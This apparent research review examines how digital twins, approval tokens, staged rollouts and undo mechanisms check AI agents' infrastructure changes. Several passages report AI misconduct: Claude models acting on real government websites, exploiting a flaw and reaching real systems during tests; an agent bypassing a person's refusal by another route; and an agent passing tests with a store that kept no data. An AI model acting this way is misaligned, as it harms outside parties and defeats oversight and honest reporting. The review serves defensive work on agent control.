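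Aether's weakest result was its precision, the share of blocked changes that were really faulty, at 64%. Aether blocked 94 of every 100 faulty changes in the eight scenarios, so at that precision it also blocked about 53 good changes. The good and faulty versions were equally common, which means it blocked roughly half of the good ones.

This would be a bigger problem in daily use, because most real changes are fine. If two in every 100 proposals were faulty, Aether would usually block both, along with about 50 of the 98 good ones. A person would have to read about 50 false alarms to find the two faults, and might soon stop reading carefully. The false alarms often came from tests that needed data missing from the graph. Counting only the test aimed at the main fault raises precision to 89%, but in practice nobody knows beforehand which test that is.

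Many of the mistakes came from the query agent, which wrote faulty database queries or misread the results. Checks that used tools such as Batfish were more reliable. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably write better queries, but they would still face the same gaps in the data.

Several other limits make the results hard to generalise. The engineers didn't test the same changes with Rela or a team of human testers, so the results don't show whether the agents do better than existing methods. Aether doesn't yet run any real router software, because emulation is still only planned. A change can also pass every test on a twin but fail in production if the twin lacks something the live system has.

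### Power grids and data centres

Twins of physical infrastructure follow the same steps, but they must calculate quantities such as electric current and heat. Electricity divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, unlike packets, which a router can send down a chosen path. If one line fails, its load shifts immediately to the others, which may overheat. Grid operators therefore test whether the grid could survive the loss of any single line.

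The twin calculates the flow on every line, removes one line, recalculates the flows and compares them with each line's limit. It then puts the line back and removes the next. In a common approximation, the flow on line *i* after the loss of line *k* is

new flow on *i* = old flow on *i* + d × old flow on *k*

where d is the fraction of line *k*'s load that moves to line *i*.

Suppose three identical power lines together carry 180 megawatts to a city, 60 each, and each line has a limit of 100. An agent proposes switching one off for maintenance. Half of its load would move to each of the other two, which would then carry 60 + ½ × 60 = 90 megawatts. That is within the limit, but if one of those two lines then failed, the last would have to carry all 180 megawatts, far above its limit. The twin should reject the change, or at least recommend waiting until demand is lower.

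Computer networks have a similar test. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and Walker, 2026) describes a language in which an engineer can ask for every single-link failure that would disconnect a network. The method finds all these failures together instead of testing the links one by one. It can rely on logic because the question is whether a path still exists, while a grid's operators also need to know how much power each remaining line would carry.

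In data centres, an agent may exceed a physical limit by moving a program from one machine to another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes using digital twins to validate an agent's decisions before anything acts on them. Cruzes notes that air cooling alone becomes impractical when a rack of computers draws more than about 20–30 kilowatts. Suppose an agent wants to move 15 kilowatts of work to a rack that already draws 18. The servers may have enough free processors, so an ordinary scheduling program might approve the move. A twin that tracks heat would calculate a total draw of 33 kilowatts and reject the move unless the rack had liquid cooling.

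The power draw of AI training rises and falls quickly as thousands of processors work in step, so averages can be misleading. The twin also has to calculate the peaks and check them against the limits of the building's power supply.

A signal weakens and picks up noise as it travels through the optical fibre between data centres. The link's margin is the difference between the signal quality that arrives and the minimum the receiver needs. If a link has a margin of 3 decibels and an agent reroutes it over a longer fibre that lowers the quality by another 4, the connection will fail even though every device has the correct settings. A twin can use the fibre's length and equipment to calculate the loss before the agent moves any traffic.

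## How far can a passed test in a digital twin be trusted?

A change that passes its test in a digital twin broke nothing the test checked, under the conditions the twin reproduced. Production may have other conditions. Edit (c), which deletes the shop's idle database replica, passes its twin test even though the shop needs the replica.

### How edit (c) passes

The agent proposes the deletion on the 22nd of the month, citing 21 days without a query. The operators delete the replica in the twin and replay the shop's traffic from the last 14 days. Every request succeeds, and the results match those from a run with the replica still in place, so the deletion passes.

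But on the last day of each month, the shop's accounting software runs a report that reads from the replica. If the operators delete the real replica, the next report will fail. The replay couldn't reveal this because the report didn't run during those 14 days.

Short recordings often miss infrequent jobs. If a 14-day recording's dates are unrelated to the job's schedule, it has about a 47% chance (14 ÷ 30) of including a monthly job, 15% for a quarterly job and 4% for a yearly one. For edit (c) the chance was zero, because the agent picked the replica for having gone 21 days without a query, and the recording came from within those 21 days. The replay therefore added no new evidence that the replica was unused. A 31-day recording would have included a month-end report. Searching the shop's scheduled jobs for the replica's address might also have found the problem, and much faster.

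### Other ways a harmful change can pass

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps between a passed test and an acceptable result: the requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, and the model gap, between the conditions a test represents and those in the real world. Even a mathematical proof that a change meets every written requirement in the twin closes neither gap. Edit (c) is an example of the model gap, because the twin's traffic lacked a job that production runs.

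A twin can also leave out some of the system's behaviour, so success in a simple twin is weak evidence about a messier environment. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment for agents that repair failing systems, and one of the failures it includes is a retry storm. A hotel booking application handles 3,000 requests a second, gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and allows up to 30 retries. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and their retries arrive together and keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended. A twin that only calculates average load would miss this, and so might one that runs the real software on an otherwise quiet machine. SREGym therefore adds background disturbances such as crashing programs and dropped packets. The agents tested in it did well on application faults but much worse on other kinds, with differences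 of up to 40% in the final results.

Missing or old data can make the twin's answer wrong even if its software is identical to production's. Suppose an agent wants to add a rule to a database table, and the database locks the table while it checks every row. If the lock lasts 30 seconds on a copy with a tenth of the rows, it might last five minutes in production, and customers couldn't check out during that time. A passed test can also stop being valid when production changes. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and classed only 14 as mainly about whether results stay valid over time.

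Tests can miss requirements that are so obvious nobody writes them down. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever value a client saved under a given name. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Comparing a twin's behaviour before and after a change catches some violations of unwritten requirements, but only in the functions that the test runs.

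Finally, the twin may only imitate outside services. The shop's twin can't contact the real payment company, so it uses a stub, a small program that returns ready-made answers. If an agent raises the number of simultaneous payment requests, the stub may accept them all, even if the real company would reject any above its limit.

I know of no good measurement of how often twins pass harmful changes, and the nearest figures come from software tests.<br>

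An audit cited by Krentsel and colleagues found that 7.8% of the "correct" solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks that are scored automatically by tests, failed the original developers' own tests. Clark and colleagues report, second-hand, that 43% of AI-made code changes escape testing and cause problems in production. That is far above the 1.6% incident rate that the FCA found for changes in general, so the two figures probably rest on different definitions of a problem.

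### Why a twin should have no live connections

Engineers could connect the test environment to a real outside service instead of imitating the service. The environment would then no longer be a twin, because actions in the test would have real effects.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic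 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

A test environment can also have a live connection that nobody knows about. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They reached real systems in three of 141,006 runs, so a team could run thousands of tests without noticing such a fault.

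Krentsel and colleagues recommend that engineers verify isolation before each evaluation and block outgoing connections by default. The shop's operators would also need to remove production passwords from the twin, since a copied server may contain them. They could then try to reach the live database and the payment company from inside the twin, and start the test only if both attempts fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access. When it detects such access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss things, so it works better alongside a network block than in place of one.

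### How many harmful changes get through

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful. The twin catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 blocked changes, about 27%, are harmful. The twin is still useful because it lowers the share of harmful changes from one in 50 among all proposals to about one in 467 among those that pass. These rates are invented, and the assumption that the twin blocks only 5% of good changes is optimistic compared with Aether, which stopped roughly half of them in its main test.

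If agents propose ten times as many changes and the rates stay the same, 20 harmful changes get through. The twin also blocks 670 changes, which somebody has to review. To still let only two harmful changes through, the twin would have to catch 99% of harmful changes instead of 90%.

Adding a second check could help a great deal or not at all. The number of harmful changes that pass both is

20 × 0.1 × m

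where m is the share of the twin's misses that the second check also misses. Suppose the second check has the same 90% detection rate. If its misses are independent of the twin's, m is 0.1 and 0.2 harmful changes remain per 1,000, or one in every 5,000 proposals. If the two checks miss exactly the same changes, m is 1 and two harmful changes remain, as if the second check didn't exist. Knowing each check's detection rate therefore isn't enough to work out how well they perform together.

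The calculation also assumes that each change gets one attempt, but an agent that receives an error message can revise its proposal and try again. If it submits five harmful versions and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Krentsel and colleagues suggest holding back some test inputs until the final evaluation, so that the agent can't adjust its work to them.

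### Why two checks may miss the same change

When one model writes both a change and its tests, the tests are likely to miss the same problems the model missed when writing the change. An agent that proposes deleting the replica because it believes the replica is unused will probably test the checkout and the product pages, but not the accounts. The tests then pass because the agent's mistaken belief also determined what they covered.

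Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in small Python programs. They collected faulty programs written by language models and asked five models to write tests for them. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the request for tests followed the faulty program in the same conversation, and 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation.

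This is probably because a model given a faulty program may treat the program's behaviour as intended and write a test that expects the wrong answer. In a related experiment, models given both the description and the program did hardly better than models given only the program. Prompting them to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap either.

Common measures of test quality can hide the problem. In both arrangements, the tests ran about 95% to 99% of the programs' lines, so they reached the faulty code, but they often checked for the wrong result. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code confirmed the bug, while only 2.98% exposed it.

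These experiments used short programs, and Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard-to-find faults, so the percentages don't carry over to infrastructure changes. The comparison is still useful because the better arrangement used the same models and only withheld the program. The shop could do the same by having a fresh session write the tests from a description of what the shop needs, before that session sees the agent's plan.

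Using a different model as a checker doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that a second model is less likely to catch.

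Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote failed to select an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

A person may be a more independent second check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these studies tested infrastructure changes, and their figures can't simply replace m in the calculation above. For instance, the 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

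The source of the evidence matters as much as who examines it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers who work from the same requirements and the same model of the environment may examine a change more thoroughly without learning whether the requirements or the model are right. For example, ten excellent reviewers could study the shop's 14-day replay and all approve edit (c), while a search through the scheduled jobs would add evidence that the replay doesn't contain.

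### Measuring a twin's fidelity

Fidelity is measurable only for a stated purpose. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose the measurements that matter, such as delay or lost packets, and the largest acceptable error for each.
2. Run the same test at the same time on the real network and on the twin.
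3. Decide in advance which runs will count as failed.
4. Collect the data with a single script, and keep the raw output.
5. Compare the two sets of results and state whether each error is within its limit.

The first and third steps prevent people from choosing a lenient standard after seeing the results. The comparison should cover the whole range of results, because a twin with the right average delay may fail to reproduce the occasional long delays that cause requests to time out.

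For some decisions, the twin only needs to rank the options correctly. *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (2026) tests a twin that helps choose the directions in which an antenna sends its signal. The score is the fraction of the twin's k best choices that are also among the k best in real measurements. If four of the twin's top five are also in the measured top five, the score is 0.8. A twin could overestimate every signal by the same amount and still score 1, which is fine for choosing a direction but not for predicting whether a connection will work.

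A twin can closely match the real system in everything it contains and still leave out something relevant. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a twin of UK airspace, separates accuracy, or closeness to real data, from fidelity. Its definition of fidelity includes completeness, which is whether the twin represents all the relevant parts. The shop's twin might accurately reproduce every response from those 14 days, but it would still be incomplete because it lacks the month-end report.

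A high pass rate inside a simulation doesn't measure how closely the simulation matches reality. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that 97.5% of object placements passed their checks in a simulated instrument-sorting task. It notes that this figure describes results within the simulation, and that only physical comparisons could show how often a plan that works in simulation fails in reality. It also warns that checks using the same biased simulation may all accept the same error.

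Because systems change, teams need to repeat these measurements. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes methods that align recordings from the twin and the real system, even if some samples are late or missing, and measure how much they differ. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tests a monitor that compares a mobile network twin's predictions with the actual results. The researchers deliberately gave the twin wrong values for the transmission power of neighbouring cells, which let them control the error exactly. However, the "live" network was a simulation built from the same model, so the experiment leaves out the unknown differences a real network would have.

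An organisation also needs to know what share of harmful changes its twin catches, which it can estimate by submitting changes it knows to be harmful. If the twin catches 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. At the lower end, about six harmful changes per 1,000 would get through instead of two. The estimate also depends on which faults people think to include, and they may forget the same ones that the twin leaves out.

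### When a partial twin is still worth using

A twin cannot copy everything, and it doesn't have to. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) describes how researchers moved away from an early ideal of copying objects down to their atoms and now try to balance fidelity against cost. In the example with 1,000 changes, the twin prevents 18 harmful changes and requires 67 reviews, fewer than four for each harmful change prevented. If a harmful change means an outage or lost data, the reviews are probably worthwhile even though two harmful changes still get through.

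To rely on a pass, people need to know what it covers. *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins* (2026) describes one model as a safe substitute for another only under defined assumptions. For the shop, the test report could state that the twin replayed all database queries from the 8th to the 21st, used a stub for payments, and didn't test any job that runs less than once a fortnight. The result for edit (c) would then be "no failure found in 14 days, monthly jobs not tested", which would give an approver a reason to ask the accounting staff about the replica.

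The operators should also record the twin's prediction before each change and compare it with what happens afterwards. If the twin predicts a peak of 420 connections and production reaches 480, they can look for the missing traffic and correct the twin. Blocked changes never run, so this comparison can't show which ones were blocked wrongly, and somebody has to review a sample of them separately.

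Checking the twin's prediction against production too early can make the twin look more accurate than it is. If the operators deleted the replica on the 22nd and checked the next day, they would find no errors and record the prediction as correct, but the report would fail more than a week later. They need to wait to judge the prediction until every job that might use the replica has had a chance to run, which could take a year for a yearly job.

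## What controls remain between approval and full deployment?

An approved change can still go wrong if the system changes before the agent acts. Some controls prevent this, and others limit or repair the damage when a bad change goes ahead.

### How a stale check took down DynamoDB

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a check that had gone out of date. Amazon blamed the outage on a bug in its automation software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

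Two kinds of program shared this work. A Planner regularly produced plans that listed the machines behind each DynamoDB endpoint, the named address to which customers connect. Three independent Enactors applied the plans to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the previous one. The failure then unfolded as follows:

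1. One Enactor passed this check and began updating the endpoints one by one, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but the answer had since changed.
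4. The faster Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in force. The regional endpoint was left with no addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS information after about two and a half hours, but the event lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers had fallen too far behind to catch up on its own, and nobody had written a recovery procedure for that situation. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

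Agents are especially prone to this problem because they may spend minutes reasoning between reading a system's state and changing it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a Kubernetes cluster, where one agent was replacing a faulty version of several programs while another prepared a canary copy of one of them. The second agent read the program's version before the repair, so it copied the faulty one. The first agent had listed the programs before the canary existed, so its repair missed the canary. Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary was left in place to receive live traffic. Across ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, uncoordinated agents produced an acceptable result in only 13% of trials.

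### Tying an approval to one plan

An approval is safer if it covers one exact plan in one known situation. A program can compute a digest of the plan, a short string that almost certainly changes if the plan does. The approval records this digest, a digest of the snapshot that the checks used, and an expiry time. Just before execution, the enforcement point computes both digests again and refuses the change if either differs or the approval has expired. A later section covers researchers' tests of approval tokens on the Greek power grid.

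The digest should cover only the facts behind the decision, such as the settings that the plan alters and the jobs that depend on them. If it covered the shop's entire database, every new order would change it and approvals would keep lapsing needlessly. A relevant change can go unnoticed, however, if the digest covers too little. Aether's separate fingerprints for each layer of a network are one way to choose what a digest covers.

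The last check and the write also have to happen as a single step. The Enactors checked just before they started, but they then had a list of endpoints to work through, so the check could be out of date by the time they made a change. Suppose plan 110 is in force when a delayed request to install plan 105 arrives. A conditional write would install plan 105 only if the plan in force had a lower number, so the request would fail however long it had been delayed. If a system doesn't offer conditional writes, a lock can stop other programs from changing the resource between the check and the write, though it makes them wait.

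Even a current plan can go wrong during execution. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) warn in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* of changes that only partly take effect and fallback modes that quietly relax the rules. In both cases the service may look healthy, so the enforcement point needs to compare the result with the plan even if no command returned an error.

### OpenKedge's execution contracts

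An agent with a valid approval could still use its access for something else. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, describe a system that gives agents no standing access. The agent submits a proposal that states the outcome it wants. OpenKedge gathers current facts, such as live traffic and the dependencies between resources, and evaluates Cedar rules against them. If the rules allow the proposal, OpenKedge creates an execution contract:

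C = (a, R, T)

Here *a* is the permitted action, *R* is the set of resources it may affect, and *T* is the period in which it may happen. For example, a contract might let an agent shut down one named server within the next ten minutes. On AWS, OpenKedge then obtains temporary credentials with matching permissions, so AWS rejects the request if the agent tries to shut down a different server or makes the attempt an hour later. OpenKedge also records each step in an evidence chain, which the next section describes.

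If PocketOS had used only credentials like these, its agent would not have found a working token in an unrelated file. But a contract can still allow more than the plan it is based on. For example, permission to change a database's settings for ten minutes may allow any connection limit and several changes in a row. The enforcement point could avoid this by running the saved plan once itself, without handing over the credentials.

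The rules also need careful design. One of He and Yu's example rules stops an agent from changing a record if a person has changed it within the last hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. An agent with a score of 0.8 or higher could therefore overwrite a person's change a second later.

The evaluation is limited to simulated scenarios and a load test, and only two of the scenarios involve infrastructure. In one, an agent tried to shut down a server that it had identified as unused, although other services depended on it. In the other, an agent tried to reduce capacity during peak traffic. OpenKedge blocked both, but He and Yu don't report how often it wrongly blocks good changes. In the load test, evaluating the rules took 11 milliseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

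Edit (c) would be a harder test than the "unused" server. AWS's resource inventory may show that one service depends on another, but it might not show that an accounting program has the replica's address in its settings.

### What an approver needs to see

Approval controls only the effects that people are asked about, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that script contains.

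The fixed bundle of information that Bilal and colleagues propose avoids much of this. For edit (c), "delete `aws_db_instance.replica`" would tell an approver very little. A useful request would contain:

- **Effect:** programs that connect to the replica will fail.
- **Evidence:** no queries for 21 days, and no failures in a 14-day replay.
- **Not tested:** monthly, quarterly and yearly jobs.
- **Recovery:** how to bring the replica back, how long that takes, and until what date it is possible.

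Software should fill in these fields from the plan and the test results, because the agent's own description may repeat the misunderstanding behind a bad plan.

A refusal must also still apply when the agent tries another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several permission requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. An enforcement point could record the effect that a person refused, such as the loss of the replica, and send any later request with the same effect back to that person.

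### Whether approvers keep reading

Some evidence suggests that people review agents' work less closely as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time. For GitHub's agent Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 points. The study also found that reviewers put less effort into their comments, and it favors habit over improvement in the agents as the explanation. That is plausible, but better code would also raise approval rates and give reviewers less to comment on.

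Experience seems to change how people supervise agents as well as how much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data indicating that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting may work well while an agent edits files, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

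Reviewers may also have too much to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If these shares have the same baseline as the growth figure, the number of requests with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 original requests. Automated reviewers covered part of the gap, as the share of requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

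The evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted requests less often than other requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, though some of those projects may have had nobody else to ask. All these figures concern code, and approvers may take more care with a request to delete a production database.

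The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do so. A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing helps while an agent prepares a change, but the change has to leave the sandbox to reach production. Asking only about risky actions would suit production better, but the paper found no product that had adopted this approach.

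He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For the remaining requests, *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. An organisation could also limit how many changes one person may approve in a day and let the rest wait. This would slow the agents down, but approval by someone who has stopped reading the requests also delays changes, without checking them.

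### Staged rollout with a stopping rule

Staged rollout protects most users from a bad change that everyone has approved. To automate it, a team has to decide beforehand what result will stop the rollout.

Take a booking website that handles 200,000 requests an hour, of which 0.2% normally fail. A new version first receives 5% of the traffic for an hour, then 25%, then all of it. The number of failures varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. For the first stage that is √20, or about 4.5. The team sets each limit about three and a half standard deviations above the expected number:

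| Share of traffic | Requests in an hour | Failures normally expected | Roll back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 20 | 35 |
| 25% | 50,000 | 100 | 135 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 400 | 470 |

If failures are independent, a harmless version has about a 0.15% chance of reaching 35 failures in the first stage, while a version that doubles the failure rate has about an 81% chance. If the faulty version passes the first stage, the second will almost certainly catch it, since about 200 requests would fail against a limit of 135. The faulty version would cause about 20 extra failures in a full first stage, compared with about 400 in an hour if it were released to everyone.

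The system can roll back at the 35th failure instead of waiting for the hour to end. The count of failures can only go up, so rolling back early doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm. If the new version fails on every request, the rollout stops after 35 requests.

Real failures often come in bursts, for instance when a payment company has a problem. Running the old version on an equal share of traffic at the same time, and comparing the two, helps to separate such problems from those caused by the change. The rule also misses anything that the team doesn't count, such as wrong prices on pages that load correctly, and faults that appear only after the stage ends. Some changes, such as deleting the shop's replica, can't be divided into stages.

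Automatic reactions can also do harm when their measurements are wrong. Later in the October 2025 outage, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, started checking new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived. Healthy servers failed the checks, and the automation took them out of service. Engineers had to turn off part of the automation to restore capacity. After the outage, AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way. An automatic rollback system could have a similar limit, such as pausing and calling a person after two rollbacks in an hour.

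### STRATUS's rule against making things worse

An agent that repairs a failing system may issue many commands, and a fixed rollback to the previous version may not cover them. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, propose that such an agent must never leave the system worse than it found it. They measure how bad a state is with a severity score:

µ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

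The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. The agent runs commands in batches of at most 20. STRATUS records the state before each batch and measures the severity µ again afterwards. If µ is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes the whole batch.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while the old version is off, then lowers it to 11 once the new one is running, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. When the new version is faulty, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15. Since each batch ends at or below the severity it started with, no series of batches can end above the initial severity.

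The argument holds only if a single agent changes the system at a time and undoing a batch restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice. The guarantee also applies only between batches, so users still experience the 22 during a successful upgrade.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 failures in the AIOpsLab test collection, compared with 6 for the next best system. In another collection, ITBench, it fixed 9 of 18. STRATUS fixed only 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab failures when it was limited to a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. So most of the benefit came from combining retries with undo.

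These are small numbers from emulated systems, and in eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS exploited the artificial faults' disappearance after a restart, whereas a wrong setting in a real system would usually persist. Production evidence is scarce in the wider field too. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, sorted 1,003 studies of reliability and scalability by where the evaluation took place, and only 15.8% used production data or deployments. That figure is approximate because a language model did much of the sorting from abstracts.

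The severity score also leaves out anything that monitoring doesn't measure. Deleting the shop's idle replica wouldn't trigger an alert, so µ would stay the same and the deletion wouldn't be rolled back. STRATUS separately protects against this by rejecting any action that can't be undone, or replacing it with one that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

### Preparing the undo before the change

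Some undo commands are impossible to write afterwards because the change destroys the information they need. *CoAgent* therefore requires every tool that changes a system to have three parts:

- **Prepare** saves whatever a reversal would need. Before a command that deletes a database, it copies the database's structure and rows.
- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state from the saved information.

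In a test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, a tool-building agent created 12 tools that could change the system, and all 12 had a reversal that ran. Lyu and colleagues label actions such as sending external mail as unrecoverable. When several agents work at once, CoAgent delays such an action until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

CoAgent deletes the saved information when the agent's session commits, which suits conflicts between agents working at the same time. The saved information would not help with edit (c), because the session would have ended long before the end of the month. Restoring saved data can also destroy newer data. If the shop changes a table at noon and restores the noon copy at two o'clock, it loses two hours of orders unless someone saves them separately.

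*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each tool with another that counteracts it, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. RAC logs every call, and if the task fails permanently, it runs the counteracting calls in reverse order. If it can't find a counterpart for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it would be dangerous in production, where a tool may lack a counterpart because its action can't be undone, so STRATUS's refusal is the safer default.

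### When the reply gets lost

Before undoing or repeating an action, an agent has to check whether it happened, because a server may carry out a request and then lose its connection before it can reply. Repeating "set the limit to 300" is harmless, but repeating "add a server" may create an extra server.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover when an action succeeds but the reply never arrives. It used 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one with a lost reply. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

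A third of the pairs used naive retry, which resends the request after an error. It duplicated the effect in 512 of 960 trials (53.3%). That is the rate when a reply has already been lost, so duplicates would be much rarer in everyday use. The main study used two small Llama models, but tests with newer commercial models showed the same gap between normal success and recovery.

One protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so that the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. With keys, duplicates fell only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that supported keys. On those three, there were no duplicates, and every agent that could do the task under normal conditions also recovered. If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check before it retries, for instance by listing the servers to see whether the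 new one already exists.

### Which actions can be undone?

Undo means different things for different actions, and the difference affects what should happen before execution:

| Kind of action | Example | What remains after recovery | What to require beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a setting | Nothing, apart from effects during the change | A record of the old value and a tested undo |
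| Compensable | Charging a customer, then refunding the money | The customer saw both transactions | A counteracting action and the details it needs |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | The whole effect | A person's approval, and a delay where possible |

The categories depend on what people count as recovery. Lyu and colleagues treat a payment as unrecoverable, but a shop that can issue a refund may accept that as recovery. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) notes that an action on an outside system can be visible to others immediately. Someone may rely on it before the agent undoes it.

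Preparation can also make an irreversible action reversible for a time. Deleting the only copy of a storage volume is irreversible, but Railway delays the deletion by 48 hours, during which the request can be reversed. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake.

### Making edit (c) recoverable

For the shop's replica, 48 hours would be too short, because the month-end accounting report runs more than a week after the agent's proposal. Instead of deleting the replica, the operators can retire it in steps:

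1. **Save a snapshot.** On the 22nd, they record the replica's data, address, settings and access rules, and check that they can restore a working database from the snapshot.
2. **Block connections.** The replica keeps running and stays in step with the main database, but it refuses all queries. Each refused attempt alerts the operators and shows where it came from.
3. **Wait 35 days.** Month-ends are never more than 31 days apart, so the wait includes at least one, with a few days left for someone to respond.
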